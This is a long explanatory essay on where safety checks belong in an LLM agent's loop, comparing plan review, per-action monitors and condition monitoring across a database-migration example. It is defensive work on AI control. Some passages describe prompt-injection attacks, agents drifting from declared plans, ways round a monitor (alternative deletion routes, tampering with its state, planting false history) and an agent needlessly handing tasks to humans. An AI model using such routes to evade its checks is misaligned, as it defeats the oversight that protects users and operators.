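# Where safety checks belong in an agent's plan execution loop

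## The execution loop and the places where a check can go

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Many current agents use a large language model (LLM) to choose the steps. These steps are often tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a database, an email service or a payment system, and some can't be undone. Developers therefore add guardrails, components outside the agent that inspect its plan or actions and can block them. Developers can set a guardrail to inspect the whole plan before work starts, inspect each action just before it runs, or monitor the facts the plan relies on and intervene when one changes.

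Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have worked for about fifty years on how a robot can notice that its plan no longer works. Most of them studied whether the plan would still reach its goal, which is a separate question from whether the plan is safe. Much of the difficulty in applying their methods to LLM agents comes from that difference.

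### The loop and the description of an action

Most planning agents run some version of a loop in which they observe the world, make a plan, carry out an action and observe again. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) presents this loop as an algorithm. The system computes a plan, executes the first remaining action, senses the new state, and calls the planner again if the next actions can no longer run. It stops when it has reached the goals or run out of actions. It senses only the facts that the last action should have changed and a list of facts that would let it improve the plan. The problems such a loop can catch depend on which facts it observes.

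The system needs a description of each action to check whether it can run next. The standard form comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* describes each action by its name, its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it) and its effects, which are split into an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that may no longer be true. Moving the robot from *a* to *b* deletes "robot at *a*" from the description of the world and adds "robot at *b*". In the simplified set notation now common, an action with preconditions P, add list A and delete list D can run in state s if P ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ D) ∪ A.

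Any fact that neither list names stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because an earlier system had to state that, for instance, boxes stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove it again after every step. The convention saves a lot of work, but it assumes that nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

The note also distinguishes an operator, the description that the planner applies to its model of the world, from a routine, the program that moves the robot. Checks during execution are needed because running a routine can have different effects from the ones its operator describes.

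The format is still used almost unchanged. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for keeping LLM agents within written rules, attaches a contract to every tool. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

### A database migration

For example, an agent might have to move a company's customer records to a new database and retire the old one. Three facts describe its progress: B (a backup exists), C (the copy in the new database is complete and current), and S (the company's application uses the new database). All three are false at the start, and the plan has four actions.

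| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | none | B becomes true |
| 2. Copy the records to the new database | none | C becomes true |
| 3. Switch the application over | C | S becomes true |
| 4. Delete the old database | B, C, S | the old database no longer exists |

The preconditions in the last row, B, C and S, define when the deletion is permitted. They are not technical requirements, because a database server will carry out a delete command from anyone with the right access, whether or not a backup exists. They protect the company only if somebody has written them down and something tests them.

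Another weakness of C is that it can become false after the copy finishes, because the application keeps writing to the old database until the switch. If a customer changes an address during that time, the new database still holds the old address. No action in the plan has C on its delete list, so C remains true in a STRIPS model.

### Three places for a check, and one that comes too late

Plan review takes place before action 1. The reviewer, a person or a program, reads all four lines of the plan and can see that the deletion comes last, after a backup. If the agent had left out the backup, the reviewer could send the plan back before any records were deleted. The reviewer cannot see whether the backup job will produce a file that can be restored.

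An action check happens just before an action runs. Before the deletion, the guardrail can query B, C and S directly. It can also read the exact command, including the database name, which a one-line plan step may omit.

Condition monitoring runs throughout execution. Suppose that, during the copying, an unrelated clean-up job removes the backup file. An action check would still allow the next action, the switch, because its only precondition is C, and no action needs B until the deletion. A monitor that watches every fact the remaining actions rely on would report the loss immediately, while the old database is still in use and a new backup is easy to make. Finding these facts means working backwards through the plan, a procedure known in planning as regression.

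Planning courses teach a version of this contrast. In *Planning and acting in the real world*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, Lascarides separates action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the entire remaining plan is feasible. She objects that an agent using action monitoring carries on until something breaks. Both terms concern feasibility. An action check and condition monitoring apply at the same points in the loop, but they can also test for permission and harm.

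A company can also audit the log after the task ends. An audit might reveal that the agent deleted the old database while C was false. The company could then correct the agent's rules before the next migration, but the changed address would still be missing from the new database.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, groups verification by similar moments: before execution, at runtime, and post hoc. Checking before execution requires a complete plan. Runtime checking works with plans the agent makes as it goes, but cannot cover actions the agent has not yet generated. Post-hoc checking helps with auditing and learning but "cannot prevent harm during execution." Of the 38 studies, 15 fall in the first group, 8 in the second and 6 in the third; the other 9 have no defined moment. The review defines runtime verification as a check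 on each action, or on a few actions ahead. It has no separate category for condition monitoring, although planning researchers have long treated that as a separate method.

### A plan that fails and a plan that harms

Suppose the new server runs out of disk space halfway through the copying. C never becomes true, so the plan cannot continue. This failure is harmless because the application still uses the old database and no customer notices anything.

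Suppose instead that the agent writes its backup to a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read. The backup exists, so B is true. The copy, the switch and the deletion all succeed, and the agent correctly reports that the task is done, even though it has also made the company's customer records public.

*Planning and Acting*, a set of textbook slides, defines failure as the preconditions of the remaining plan not being met. This is the usual definition in planning, and it covers the full disk but not the public folder, where the preconditions are met at every step. Adding a precondition that the folder be private would cover that case, but others would remain because, as the slides explain, nobody can finish listing everything an action requires or everything it might cause. This difficulty is known as the qualification problem. It is worse for safety than for feasibility, because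 an action whose technical precondition is missing from the planner's model will often stop with an error that somebody notices, while a missing safety condition may produce no error at all.

Engineers who build robots already separate progress checks from safety checks. According to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), an execution system may watch whether an action is stuck, failing or taking too long, and respond by halting and replanning. It may also watch the state for unsafe conditions and trigger a corrective action. A progress check alone can miss a hazard, such as a person standing in the path of an arm that is moving on schedule.

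In work on LLM agents, He et al. call the two sides of this distinction utility and conformance. A run has utility if the environment ends up as the user intended, and conformance if every tool call kept to its contract and the whole run kept to policy. They count a run as successful only if it has both. An airline agent that cancels a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown may do what the customer asked but still break the airline's rules. Dantas et al. favour a single measure, the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property. A guardrail that blocks everything would have a safe success rate of zero despite perfect conformance.

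Both measures depend on which rules someone has formalised. The public backup counts as safe under both unless there is a rule about storage folders.

### What there is to read before the first action

Plan review requires a plan, and LLM agents do not always have one. Agents commonly work in one of three ways. Some declare a plan in advance and others write a program that calls tools, and both give a reviewer something complete to read. The third kind picks its next step after each observation, so there is no complete plan to review.

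The declared plan is the form closest to classical planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, usually a strong LLM, that writes out all the steps as a numbered list, a structured data file or a graph of dependent tasks. An executor then carries them out. An optional verifier, human or automated, reads the plan before the executor starts, which for the migration would mean reading four lines.

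A four-line plan can still leave a lot out. The executor may itself be an LLM agent that works out how to do each step, in which case a reviewer who approves "copy the records" has not seen the commands that will be run. The data can also change while the plan stays fixed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker who hides instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection) cannot add a tool call to a fixed plan but can still alter the inputs to the calls already in it. And unless something enforces the declared plan, the agent can depart from it, which is known as drift. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found that agents whose plans were not enforced kept to the declared structure in fewer than half of their runs on three of four benchmarks.

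The step-by-step form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At time t the agent chooses an action aₜ based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of all observations and actions so far. Between actions it may write a "thought", which is text that goes into the context and has no effect on the outside world. A thought can contain a plan, for instance to back up first and then copy, but the next thought can replace it, and nothing requires the agent to write a plan before it acts. An action check suits this form well because it needs only one proposed action and the history behind it.

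Some agents plan several actions at a time. The method in *As Expected?* (2026) does this because choosing each action separately requires another call to the model. The agent proposes a batch of actions along with the results it expects, then compares those expectations with what it observes. A reviewer could read the proposed actions one batch at a time.

In the third form, the model writes a program. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking the expenses of 20 employees. One script makes all the lookups, instead of 20 separate rounds through the model, and returns only the people who went over their limits. A script can also contain loops and conditions. For example, a migration script might count the records in both databases and switch the application over only if the counts match. A reviewer could read both branches before either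 ran.

Software can also read the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's script into a finite model of its possible runs and checks that model against rules before any tool runs. It accepts only a subset of Python that excludes arbitrary while-loops. In the model, a loop can continue or stop at any round, so the model includes runs that could never happen, and the checker may reject a safe plan because of one of them. *CaMeLoT* leaves to runtime checks any requirement that depends on actual values, such as which address a message goes to.

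A program still allows such checks. In Anthropic's system, the script pauses at each tool call until the developer's software supplies the result, so an action check fits naturally there. According to the documentation, a script helps little when the model has to reason over each result before choosing the next call. For such a task, the agent would have to write a series of short scripts, and its reviewer would again have to read the plan in pieces. Looking at the field as a whole, Dantas and colleagues similarly find that neither the step-by-step form nor the fixed workflow graph allows both a complete check in advance and open-ended planning.

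### Where the three positions part

The case for reviewing the plan before the first action is that some hazards come from the combination of steps, and a review can stop them while there is still nothing to undo. The case for checking each action is that an agent does harm through particular actions, and a guardrail can check the actual command against the actual state only when the agent is about to act. The case for monitoring conditions is that a plan stays safe only while the facts behind it hold, so a change in those facts should trigger the check, rather than the arrival of the next step.

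A system can combine these checks. He et al. verify the plan first and then check every call. But each check adds overhead, and a developer with limited resources has to decide which one to rely on most. That choice depends on four questions. Which hazards can each check detect? How long does an approved plan stay valid when customers keep changing their records while the agent works? How much computation, delay and human attention does the checking require? And what should happen after a check fails, when the application has already moved to the new database and the backup is missing?

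## The case for reviewing the whole plan before execution

Reviewing the whole plan can catch a problem before the agent has done anything. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and book a later one with a friend's credit card. One of the airline rules that He and colleagues used to test Soteria requires payment to come from the passenger's own profile. A guardrail that checks one action at a time would allow the cancellation, which breaks no rule, and then block the booking, leaving the passenger without a flight. A reviewer who reads both steps together would find the payment problem while the passenger still has the original ticket.

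Reviewing the whole plan also lets the reviewer decide once. A person who approves the database migration reads four lines before the work starts instead of answering four separate requests while the agent waits. Because the reviewer sees all the steps together, the review can cover what the agent must do later, such as undoing a temporary change.

### Stepping through the plan

Planning researchers have an exact definition of a valid plan. In *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a plan solves a problem if its actions, applied in order from the initial state, lead to a state that contains every goal fact. Each action's preconditions must hold in the state that the earlier actions produced.

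A program that tests this is called a plan validator. VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox presented in 2004, is widely used. It reads plans and problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard format that grew out of STRIPS. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which describes the possible actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

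For the migration, R means "the old database is retired", which the deletion makes true. The initial state is empty, and the goal is for both S ("the application uses the new database") and R to be true. The validator starts from the initial state and updates it after each action.

| Action | State before | Preconditions | Test | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | { } | none | passes | {B} |
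| 2. Copy | {B} | none | passes | {B, C} |
| 3. Switch | {B, C} | C | passes | {B, C, S} |
| 4. Delete | {B, C, S} | B, C, S | passes | {B, C, S, R} |

The last state contains S and R, so the plan is valid. If the agent leaves out the backup, the state before the deletion is only {C, S}, and the validator can report which step fails and which fact is missing. The test takes little computation because it needs one pass through the plan, whereas finding a plan can mean searching a huge number of possible sequences.

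The same kind of test works on plans that LLMs write. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the LLM gets a task in ordinary English, including requirements such as a server having free capacity. A PDDL model hidden from the LLM determines whether each action was possible.

A validator establishes that a plan can run and will reach its goal. It checks safety only where someone has written a safety condition into the planning model. For example, if the deletion's preconditions didn't require a backup, a plan without one would pass.

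### Rules over the whole sequence

A company can guard against that omission by keeping its safety rules separate from the descriptions of actions. "Never delete before a backup exists" is a rule about a sequence, and temporal logic is the usual notation for such rules. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as safe if the finite sequence of states and actions it produces satisfies a temporal formula. Temporal logic was the most common formal method in their review, used in 13 of the 38 studies.

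The notation adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds in every state, F φ means that φ holds now or in some later state, and φ W ψ means that φ holds at least until ψ does. A first attempt at the backup rule could be:

¬R W B

In words, the old database is not retired until a backup exists. The four-step plan satisfies this formula because B becomes true in the first step and R only in the last.

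Now suppose the agent adds a step after the copy that removes the backup file to free disk space. The formula still holds, because a backup did exist at one point, but the deletion now destroys the only other copy of the old data. A better rule applies at the moment of deletion:

G (delete → B)

B must be true whenever the next action is the deletion. The longer plan breaks this rule, and a checker that steps through the states will find the violation before the agent takes any action. The two formulas look like translations of the same English sentence, which is one reason writing such rules takes care.

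Some rules require a later action. One rule in He and colleagues' tests requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards, written as G (write → F read). A check on a single action cannot enforce this rule. When the agent proposes the write, it has not broken the rule, because it may still read the file later. An audit at the end can report that the agent never read the file back, but by then the agent may have relied on a corrupt file. A plan reviewer can look for the read in the later steps and reject the plan if it is missing.

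### Conditions to leave alone and conditions to put back

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed building such constraints into planners in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They worried that a planner told only to reach a goal will use any means its model allows. An agent asked to free disk space might delete files that somebody needs. They proposed two kinds of constraint that a user could state once and apply to every task.

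The first, *dont-disturb*, requires that a given condition, if it holds in the initial state, still holds after every action in the plan. One example protects files that have no copy on tape, using the condition "this is still a file, or it has been written to tape". Every existing file meets this condition at the start because it is still a file. Deleting it makes that half false, so the plan can delete a file only if it has already been written to tape.

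For the migration, the matching condition is B ∨ ¬R, which means that a backup exists or the old database does. This is stricter than the rule about the moment of deletion, because it also forbids the agent from deleting the old database and then discarding the backup.

The other constraint, *restore*, allows the agent to disturb a condition as long as it holds again when the plan ends. Suppose the agent stops customers from changing their records during the copying, so that the new database does not fall behind. If the plan never lifts this pause, the application will still accept no changes after the plan ends. A reviewer with the whole plan can check whether a later step lifts the pause, which a guardrail that approves the pause as a single action cannot do.

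Both constraints compare the plan with the state of the world before the agent acts. The agent doesn't have to repair what was already broken, which keeps the constraints easy to satisfy but also means they cover only half of Asimov's law. Weld and Etzioni left aside the other half, which forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through its inaction.

### Holding the agent to its plan

Approving a plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. The plan-then-execute pattern addresses this by finalizing the plan before the agent reads any outside material, so hidden instructions in a web page can't add a step. Del Rosario and colleagues compare this to control-flow integrity, a software security property that stops an attacker from changing the order in which a program runs its instructions.

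They recommend reinforcing the plan by limiting the executor's permissions at each step. If step 1 is to calculate a total and step 2 is to email it, the executor should have only the calculator during step 1 and receive the email tool when step 2 begins. In the migration, the agent would not have permission to delete anything until it reached the fourth line. An injected instruction to delete the database during the copying would then fail for lack of access, even if the LLM tried to follow it.

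An attacker can still tamper with the data passed between steps. In Del Rosario and colleagues' example, an agent summarises a report from the web and emails it to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a phishing message into the report, and the agent will deliver it while following its plan exactly. The pattern also locks in any mistakes in the plan itself, so Del Rosario and colleagues suggest that an automated reviewer use a different prompt or model from the planner to make shared mistakes less likely.

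A reviewer can also attach limits to its approval. In *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an LLM compares the plan with safety criteria specific to the user, then approves it, approves it with limits on how the agent may use its tools, or sends it back for a new plan. The criteria depend on the user because advice that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to some, such as recommending a common painkiller to someone who takes anticoagulants. This review needs no formal model, but it doesn't prove that a plan is safe because it relies on an LLM's judgement.

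### Soteria: a proof about the plan, then control over its execution

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, combines formal verification of the plan with enforcement while the agent works. For a new domain, an LLM drafts formal rules and tool contracts from the written policy, and people then go through the policy clause by clause to correct the draft and add what it missed. One of the airline rules requires every call that cancels a reservation to follow an earlier call confirming that none of that reservation's flights has already departed.

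For each task, a planner LLM writes the plan as a small program made of stages joined by tool calls, with conditions that determine which call comes next. A plan to cancel a reservation might look up the booking, calculate its age, cancel it if it is no more than 24 hours old and otherwise refuse. For standard procedures such as refunds, the planner can also reuse sub-plans that Soteria has already verified. A plan cannot loop back to an earlier stage.

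Soteria then checks every branch of the plan without calling any tool. It can't know what the tools will return, so in place of the single state in the migration table it uses a formula, Σ(s), that covers every situation in which the plan could reach stage s. It tests three properties:

- **Contracts:** every call must meet the tool's precondition P. If g is the condition that leads to the call, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
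- **Progress:** the agent must be able to reach every stage, and at least one way forward must be open at each stage before the end.
- **Policy:** every path must obey the rules. Soteria keeps a hypothetical log of the calls on each path and tests the rules against it.

The cancellation plan above fails the policy test because on one path the log contains a cancellation but no check for departed flights. Dafny, an automated program verifier, detects the failure, and Soteria sends the planner a message identifying the broken rule. In the main experiments, the planner could retry up to eight times. If no retry produced a fully verified plan, Soteria used the best partly verified one.

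He and colleagues describe two ways to run the resulting plan. In strict mode, which is available only for fully verified plans, the executor can make only the calls that the plan allows at its current stage. If it tries to cancel when the plan has reached the check for departed flights, Soteria blocks the call and lists the ones available. Strict mode also blocks harmless calls that the plan doesn't contain, such as looking up a second booking when the passenger asks to see it just before the cancellation.

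In guided mode, the executor receives the plan as a flowchart that gets shorter as results come in. The executor may depart from the plan, but a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any violation.

The experiments used guided mode, so they measure plan review and action checks together. They covered 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and general computer work, with four LLMs. Soteria had no rule violations in any setting. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. On the computer tasks, Soteria completed 18.6% and the best alternative 11.6%.

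The zero is less informative than it looks. The monitor blocks the same calls that the experiment counts as violations, so a zero shows that the monitor works, and says little about whether the rules were the right ones. To find out what the plan contributed, He and colleagues added the components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Components | Violations (GPT-5.4-mini) | Violations (Gemini 3 Flash) | Safe success (GPT-5.4-mini) | Safe success (Gemini 3 Flash) |
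|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| + verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| + sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| + monitor | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Verification alone removed three violations with each model. The executor could still depart from the verified plan, and some plans had not passed every test. Plan review thus performed weakly when the plan was only a recommendation. How well a binding plan would work is still unknown, because He and colleagues report no results for strict mode.

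The plan seems to have helped most with finishing the task. Without it, Opus often looked up everything a retail customer's request required and then transferred the customer to a human. Opus made the expected change in all the tasks that needed one when it had a plan, but in only 57% of them when it didn't. The gain was smaller for a weaker model. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success. AgentSpec, which monitors actions without a plan, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

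Sub-plans made verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write everything as a single plan. The method therefore suits a company that handles the same few procedures every day better than one whose tasks are all different.

### Proving the policy instead of the plan

Formal proof can also be used before execution to check the guardrail itself. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a safety request in plain language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. An LLM turns the request into a short Python function that allows or denies an action, together with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system prompts the user to clarify ambiguities, runs automatically generated tests and then tries to prove that the function meets those conditions.

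The proof has the form {P} f {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before function f runs, then Q holds when it finishes. Nagini, a program verifier, either proves this or returns an error that the LLM uses to revise the code. While the agent runs, the finished function checks each proposed action.

VeriGuard therefore does its slow reasoning in advance, as plan review does, but never reads a plan. This suits agents that choose one step at a time. But it can't find a problem in a task's later steps before the agent takes the earlier ones.

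Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence. With VeriGuard, none succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A simpler guardrail, in which an LLM judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components in turn, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification, so the proof was not what stopped the attacks. The proof gives assurance about cases outside the test set, provided that the conditions P and Q express what the user wanted, which the researchers leave the user to confirm by hand.

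### When the formal rules are wrong

The same dependence is the main objection to checking plans formally. Suppose an LLM translates a description of the migration into PDDL and wrongly lists B as true at the start. A plan with no backup step would then satisfy every rule about backups and pass validation, so the company would have a plan certified as safe that deletes its only copy of the old data. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which has machine-checked proofs for its tool-call guardrail, accordingly limits its guarantees to the formal specification and to inputs that can be trusted.

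Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. They cite *Planetarium*, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues first published in July 2024, on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and correct PDDL problems, drawn from three standard planning puzzles about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues converted each LLM translation and the correct version into graphs and tested whether the two described the same problem.

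With no additional training, GPT-4o produced PDDL that a program could read in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. The best model that the researchers trained for the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2%. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% matters most for plan review because it means that a successful run of the planner is almost no evidence that the translation is correct.

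The percentages themselves are out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of 60 *Planetarium* problems, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% of cases, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% with or without the example. GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, reached 27% without it and 42% with it, close to the original range.

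Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found similar accuracy on less tidy language. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Six LLMs from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts in the model, and the right answer was to say so, but each LLM produced a formal goal for two to four of these 45. In a safety rule, that error would be hard to notice. For example, "Customers must not be inconvenienced" has no counterpart among B, C, S and R. If a translator offered S as the nearest match, any completed migration would satisfy the rule.

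These newer results weaken the objection but do not remove it. Both studies gave the LLM a correct description of the available actions, and neither asked it to translate a safety policy. Translations of problems with quantities and durations also remain difficult to assess. Rosa and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 matched the reference answer in at most a quarter of these cases, although almost all of its answers passed the automatic checks. A mismatch can be a harmless difference in wording, so the true error rate is unknown. They also could not rely on an LLM to judge the translations, because their LLM critic agreed with a human on 13 of the 24 they sampled.

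Translation into temporal logic involves a similar choice. According to *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), systems that fill in fixed templates are reliable but can express less, while neural translators are fluent but not guaranteed to be correct.

### Writing a few rules by hand

A defender of plan review can reply that the most important rules don't need automatic translation. The migration needs perhaps four: keep a backup or the old database at all times, never make customer records public, lift any pause on customer changes, and delete only the database that the task names. An engineer can write these once for use in every later migration.

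A small set of rules is easier to get right than a translation of every new task, but a person still has to test it. Soteria's three test domains needed 24, 33 and 41 rules, and each set took a few hours to prepare. When He and colleagues audited their results, they found that some rules were missing or wrongly encoded, and had to correct them.

Reading the rules carefully may not be enough. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39% of the time. With a tool that described in plain language which requests a policy would allow, accuracy rose to 93%. For the backup rule, a similar tool could show the engineer the plan that removes the backup before the deletion and ask whether the rule should permit it. The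 engineer would immediately see that the formula ¬R W B wrongly allows this plan.

Even if the rules are correct, the model of the actions can be wrong. In this model, C stays true even if a customer has changed an address during the copying. Adding a rule that C must hold at the deletion doesn't help, because the validator would test that rule against the same mistaken state. Soteria's proofs likewise depend on each tool behaving as its contract describes. When a tool returns a result that contradicts its contract, Soteria stops the run because the proof no longer applies. To find the outdated address, the agent would have to compare the two databases just before the switch, which it can do only once the plan is under way.

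## The case for checking every action before it runs

An action check could catch the outdated address because it tests the actual command against the state of the world just before the agent acts.

Often the exact command does not exist until just before it runs. The last line of the migration plan reads "delete the old database", but the agent may have to look up that database's name during the task. If the lookup returns two similar names and the agent picks the wrong one, the plan is still correct, yet the command would destroy another team's data. An action check can read the name in the command and find out which application uses that database. It also only has to handle the results the tools actually returned, whereas Soteria has to prove a plan safe for every result they might return.

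When an agent chooses one step at a time, a guardrail can check only the next action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes such an agent as a function that takes the user's instruction u and the current state sᵢ and returns a single action, aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). The guardrail can compare aᵢ only with the instruction, the state and what has happened so far.

### What a monitor can enforce

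Fred Schneider studied this kind of guardrail in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and operating-system access controls do. Such a monitor has information about the steps so far and the proposed next step, but not about later ones. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule is a "safety property".

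The term has a technical meaning here. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point, after which no later step can put it right. Let Γ be the set of runs that the rule allows, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. Then:

if σ ∉ Γ, there is some i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

A monitor cannot rely on a later step to repair a violation, because the program might stop before that step. It has to forbid the partial run that breaks the rule, which also forbids any complete run in which a later step would have repaired the violation. The monitor must also decide after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if no later step can repair a violation and every violation shows up within a finite part of the run.

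The rule "Never delete the old database without a backup" meets this definition, because nothing the agent does after such a deletion can undo the violation. The rule "Lift the pause on customer changes" does not meet it, because the agent may still lift the pause later, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the seller except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can choose not to act.

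Adding a deadline makes the rule about the pause a safety property, but this helps only in part. If the rule allows at most ten actions before the agent lifts the pause, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the eleventh action. This satisfies the rule, but customers still can't change their records. If the deadline is in minutes, the monitor can't enforce the rule at all, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. So there are also some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce.

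*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to guardrails that approve or block an LLM agent's tool calls. One example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived. But when payments are irreversible and the guardrail must decide before they run, it cannot enforce the rule. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

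Even with these limits, action checks can enforce the rules that matter most in the migration. Deleting data, paying money and publishing records are individual actions that an agent often cannot undo, and rules against them are usually safety properties. A company can also write a separate monitor for each rule, because Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules.

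### An automaton for the backup rule

Schneider described enforceable rules as automata. An automaton is always in one of a set of states, and each step of the program moves it to a new state or leaves it where it is. If it has no move for the next step, the monitor stops the program. One of Schneider's examples needs only two states to forbid sending messages after reading a file. The rule "no deletion without a backup" also needs two:

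| Current state | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | Backup job succeeds | Backup exists |
| No backup | Delete the old database | No move: block |
| No backup | Anything else | No backup |
| Backup exists | Remove the backup | No backup |
| Backup exists | Anything else, including the deletion | Backup exists |

For the original four-step plan, the automaton starts in "No backup" and moves to "Backup exists" when the backup job succeeds. The copy and the switch don't change the state, so the guardrail allows the deletion. If the agent removes the backup to free disk space after the copy, the automaton returns to "No backup". That state has no transition for the deletion, so the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail can make this decision from the automaton's current state, without seeing the plan.

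The first row depends on the backup job succeeding. If the automaton changed state as soon as the agent proposed a backup, a failed job would count as a backup, and the guardrail would later allow the deletion.

An automaton that tracks only the agent's own steps can also miss changes made by other processes. If an unrelated clean-up job removes the backup file, the automaton stays in the "Backup exists" state and allows the deletion. The guardrail can catch this by checking that the file still exists just before the deletion runs. A good action check therefore uses both the history of the run and a fresh check of the current state.

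Schneider adds that whoever writes the rule must identify every way to perform the forbidden action. An agent might delete a database with a database command, by erasing its files, or by shutting down the rented server that holds it. If the automaton recognizes only the database command, the agent could still delete the database in the other two ways. The agent must also be unable to alter the automaton's state, which takes some care when the agent can run shell commands on the same machine.

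### Rules that people write by hand

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules for LLM agents. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and the response. The backup rule could look like this:

```
rule @protect_old_database
trigger delete_database
check !backup_exists
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes a deletion, AgentSpec tests the condition "no backup exists" and ends the run if it is true. The condition is a short program that can use the user's request and the run so far. A rule can also consult the user, make the LLM reconsider or carry out a preset action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. A new employee might have the same name, so the rule asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. In tests, AgentSpec stopped unsafe code in more than 90% of cases.

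AgentSpec can also apply a rule when the agent declares its task finished. A company could use this to lift a forgotten pause, with a rule that checks at the end of the task whether the pause is still on and lifts it if so. This goes beyond Schneider's monitors because the guardrail adds an action of its own. The rule works only if the agent declares that it has finished.

Other rule languages concentrate on the order of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides terms such as "Before" and "After" for this purpose. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used temporal logic to write rules such as this one:

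G (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier point", so the rule requires an approval before any destructive action. Five rules of this form were applied to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks tool-using agents with hidden instructions. In 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, at least one rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and at that call in another 17.7%. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%. Guardrails that check one action at a time would therefore have had a chance to stop about 70% of these attacks.

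The same rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, and on 79.2% of harmless runs in banking. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires approval for payments flags every payment. The experiment therefore measured how often attacks involve risky types of action, and provides little evidence about the value of checking the history.

The history can also be false. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule about where payment details came from and found that an attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line of text, which worked in 94% to 99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. They prevented this by tying the details to the lookup that produced them. In the migration, a guardrail should likewise accept the backup system's report that a backup exists, and ignore the same claim in a file the agent has read.

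### Checkers that learn from examples

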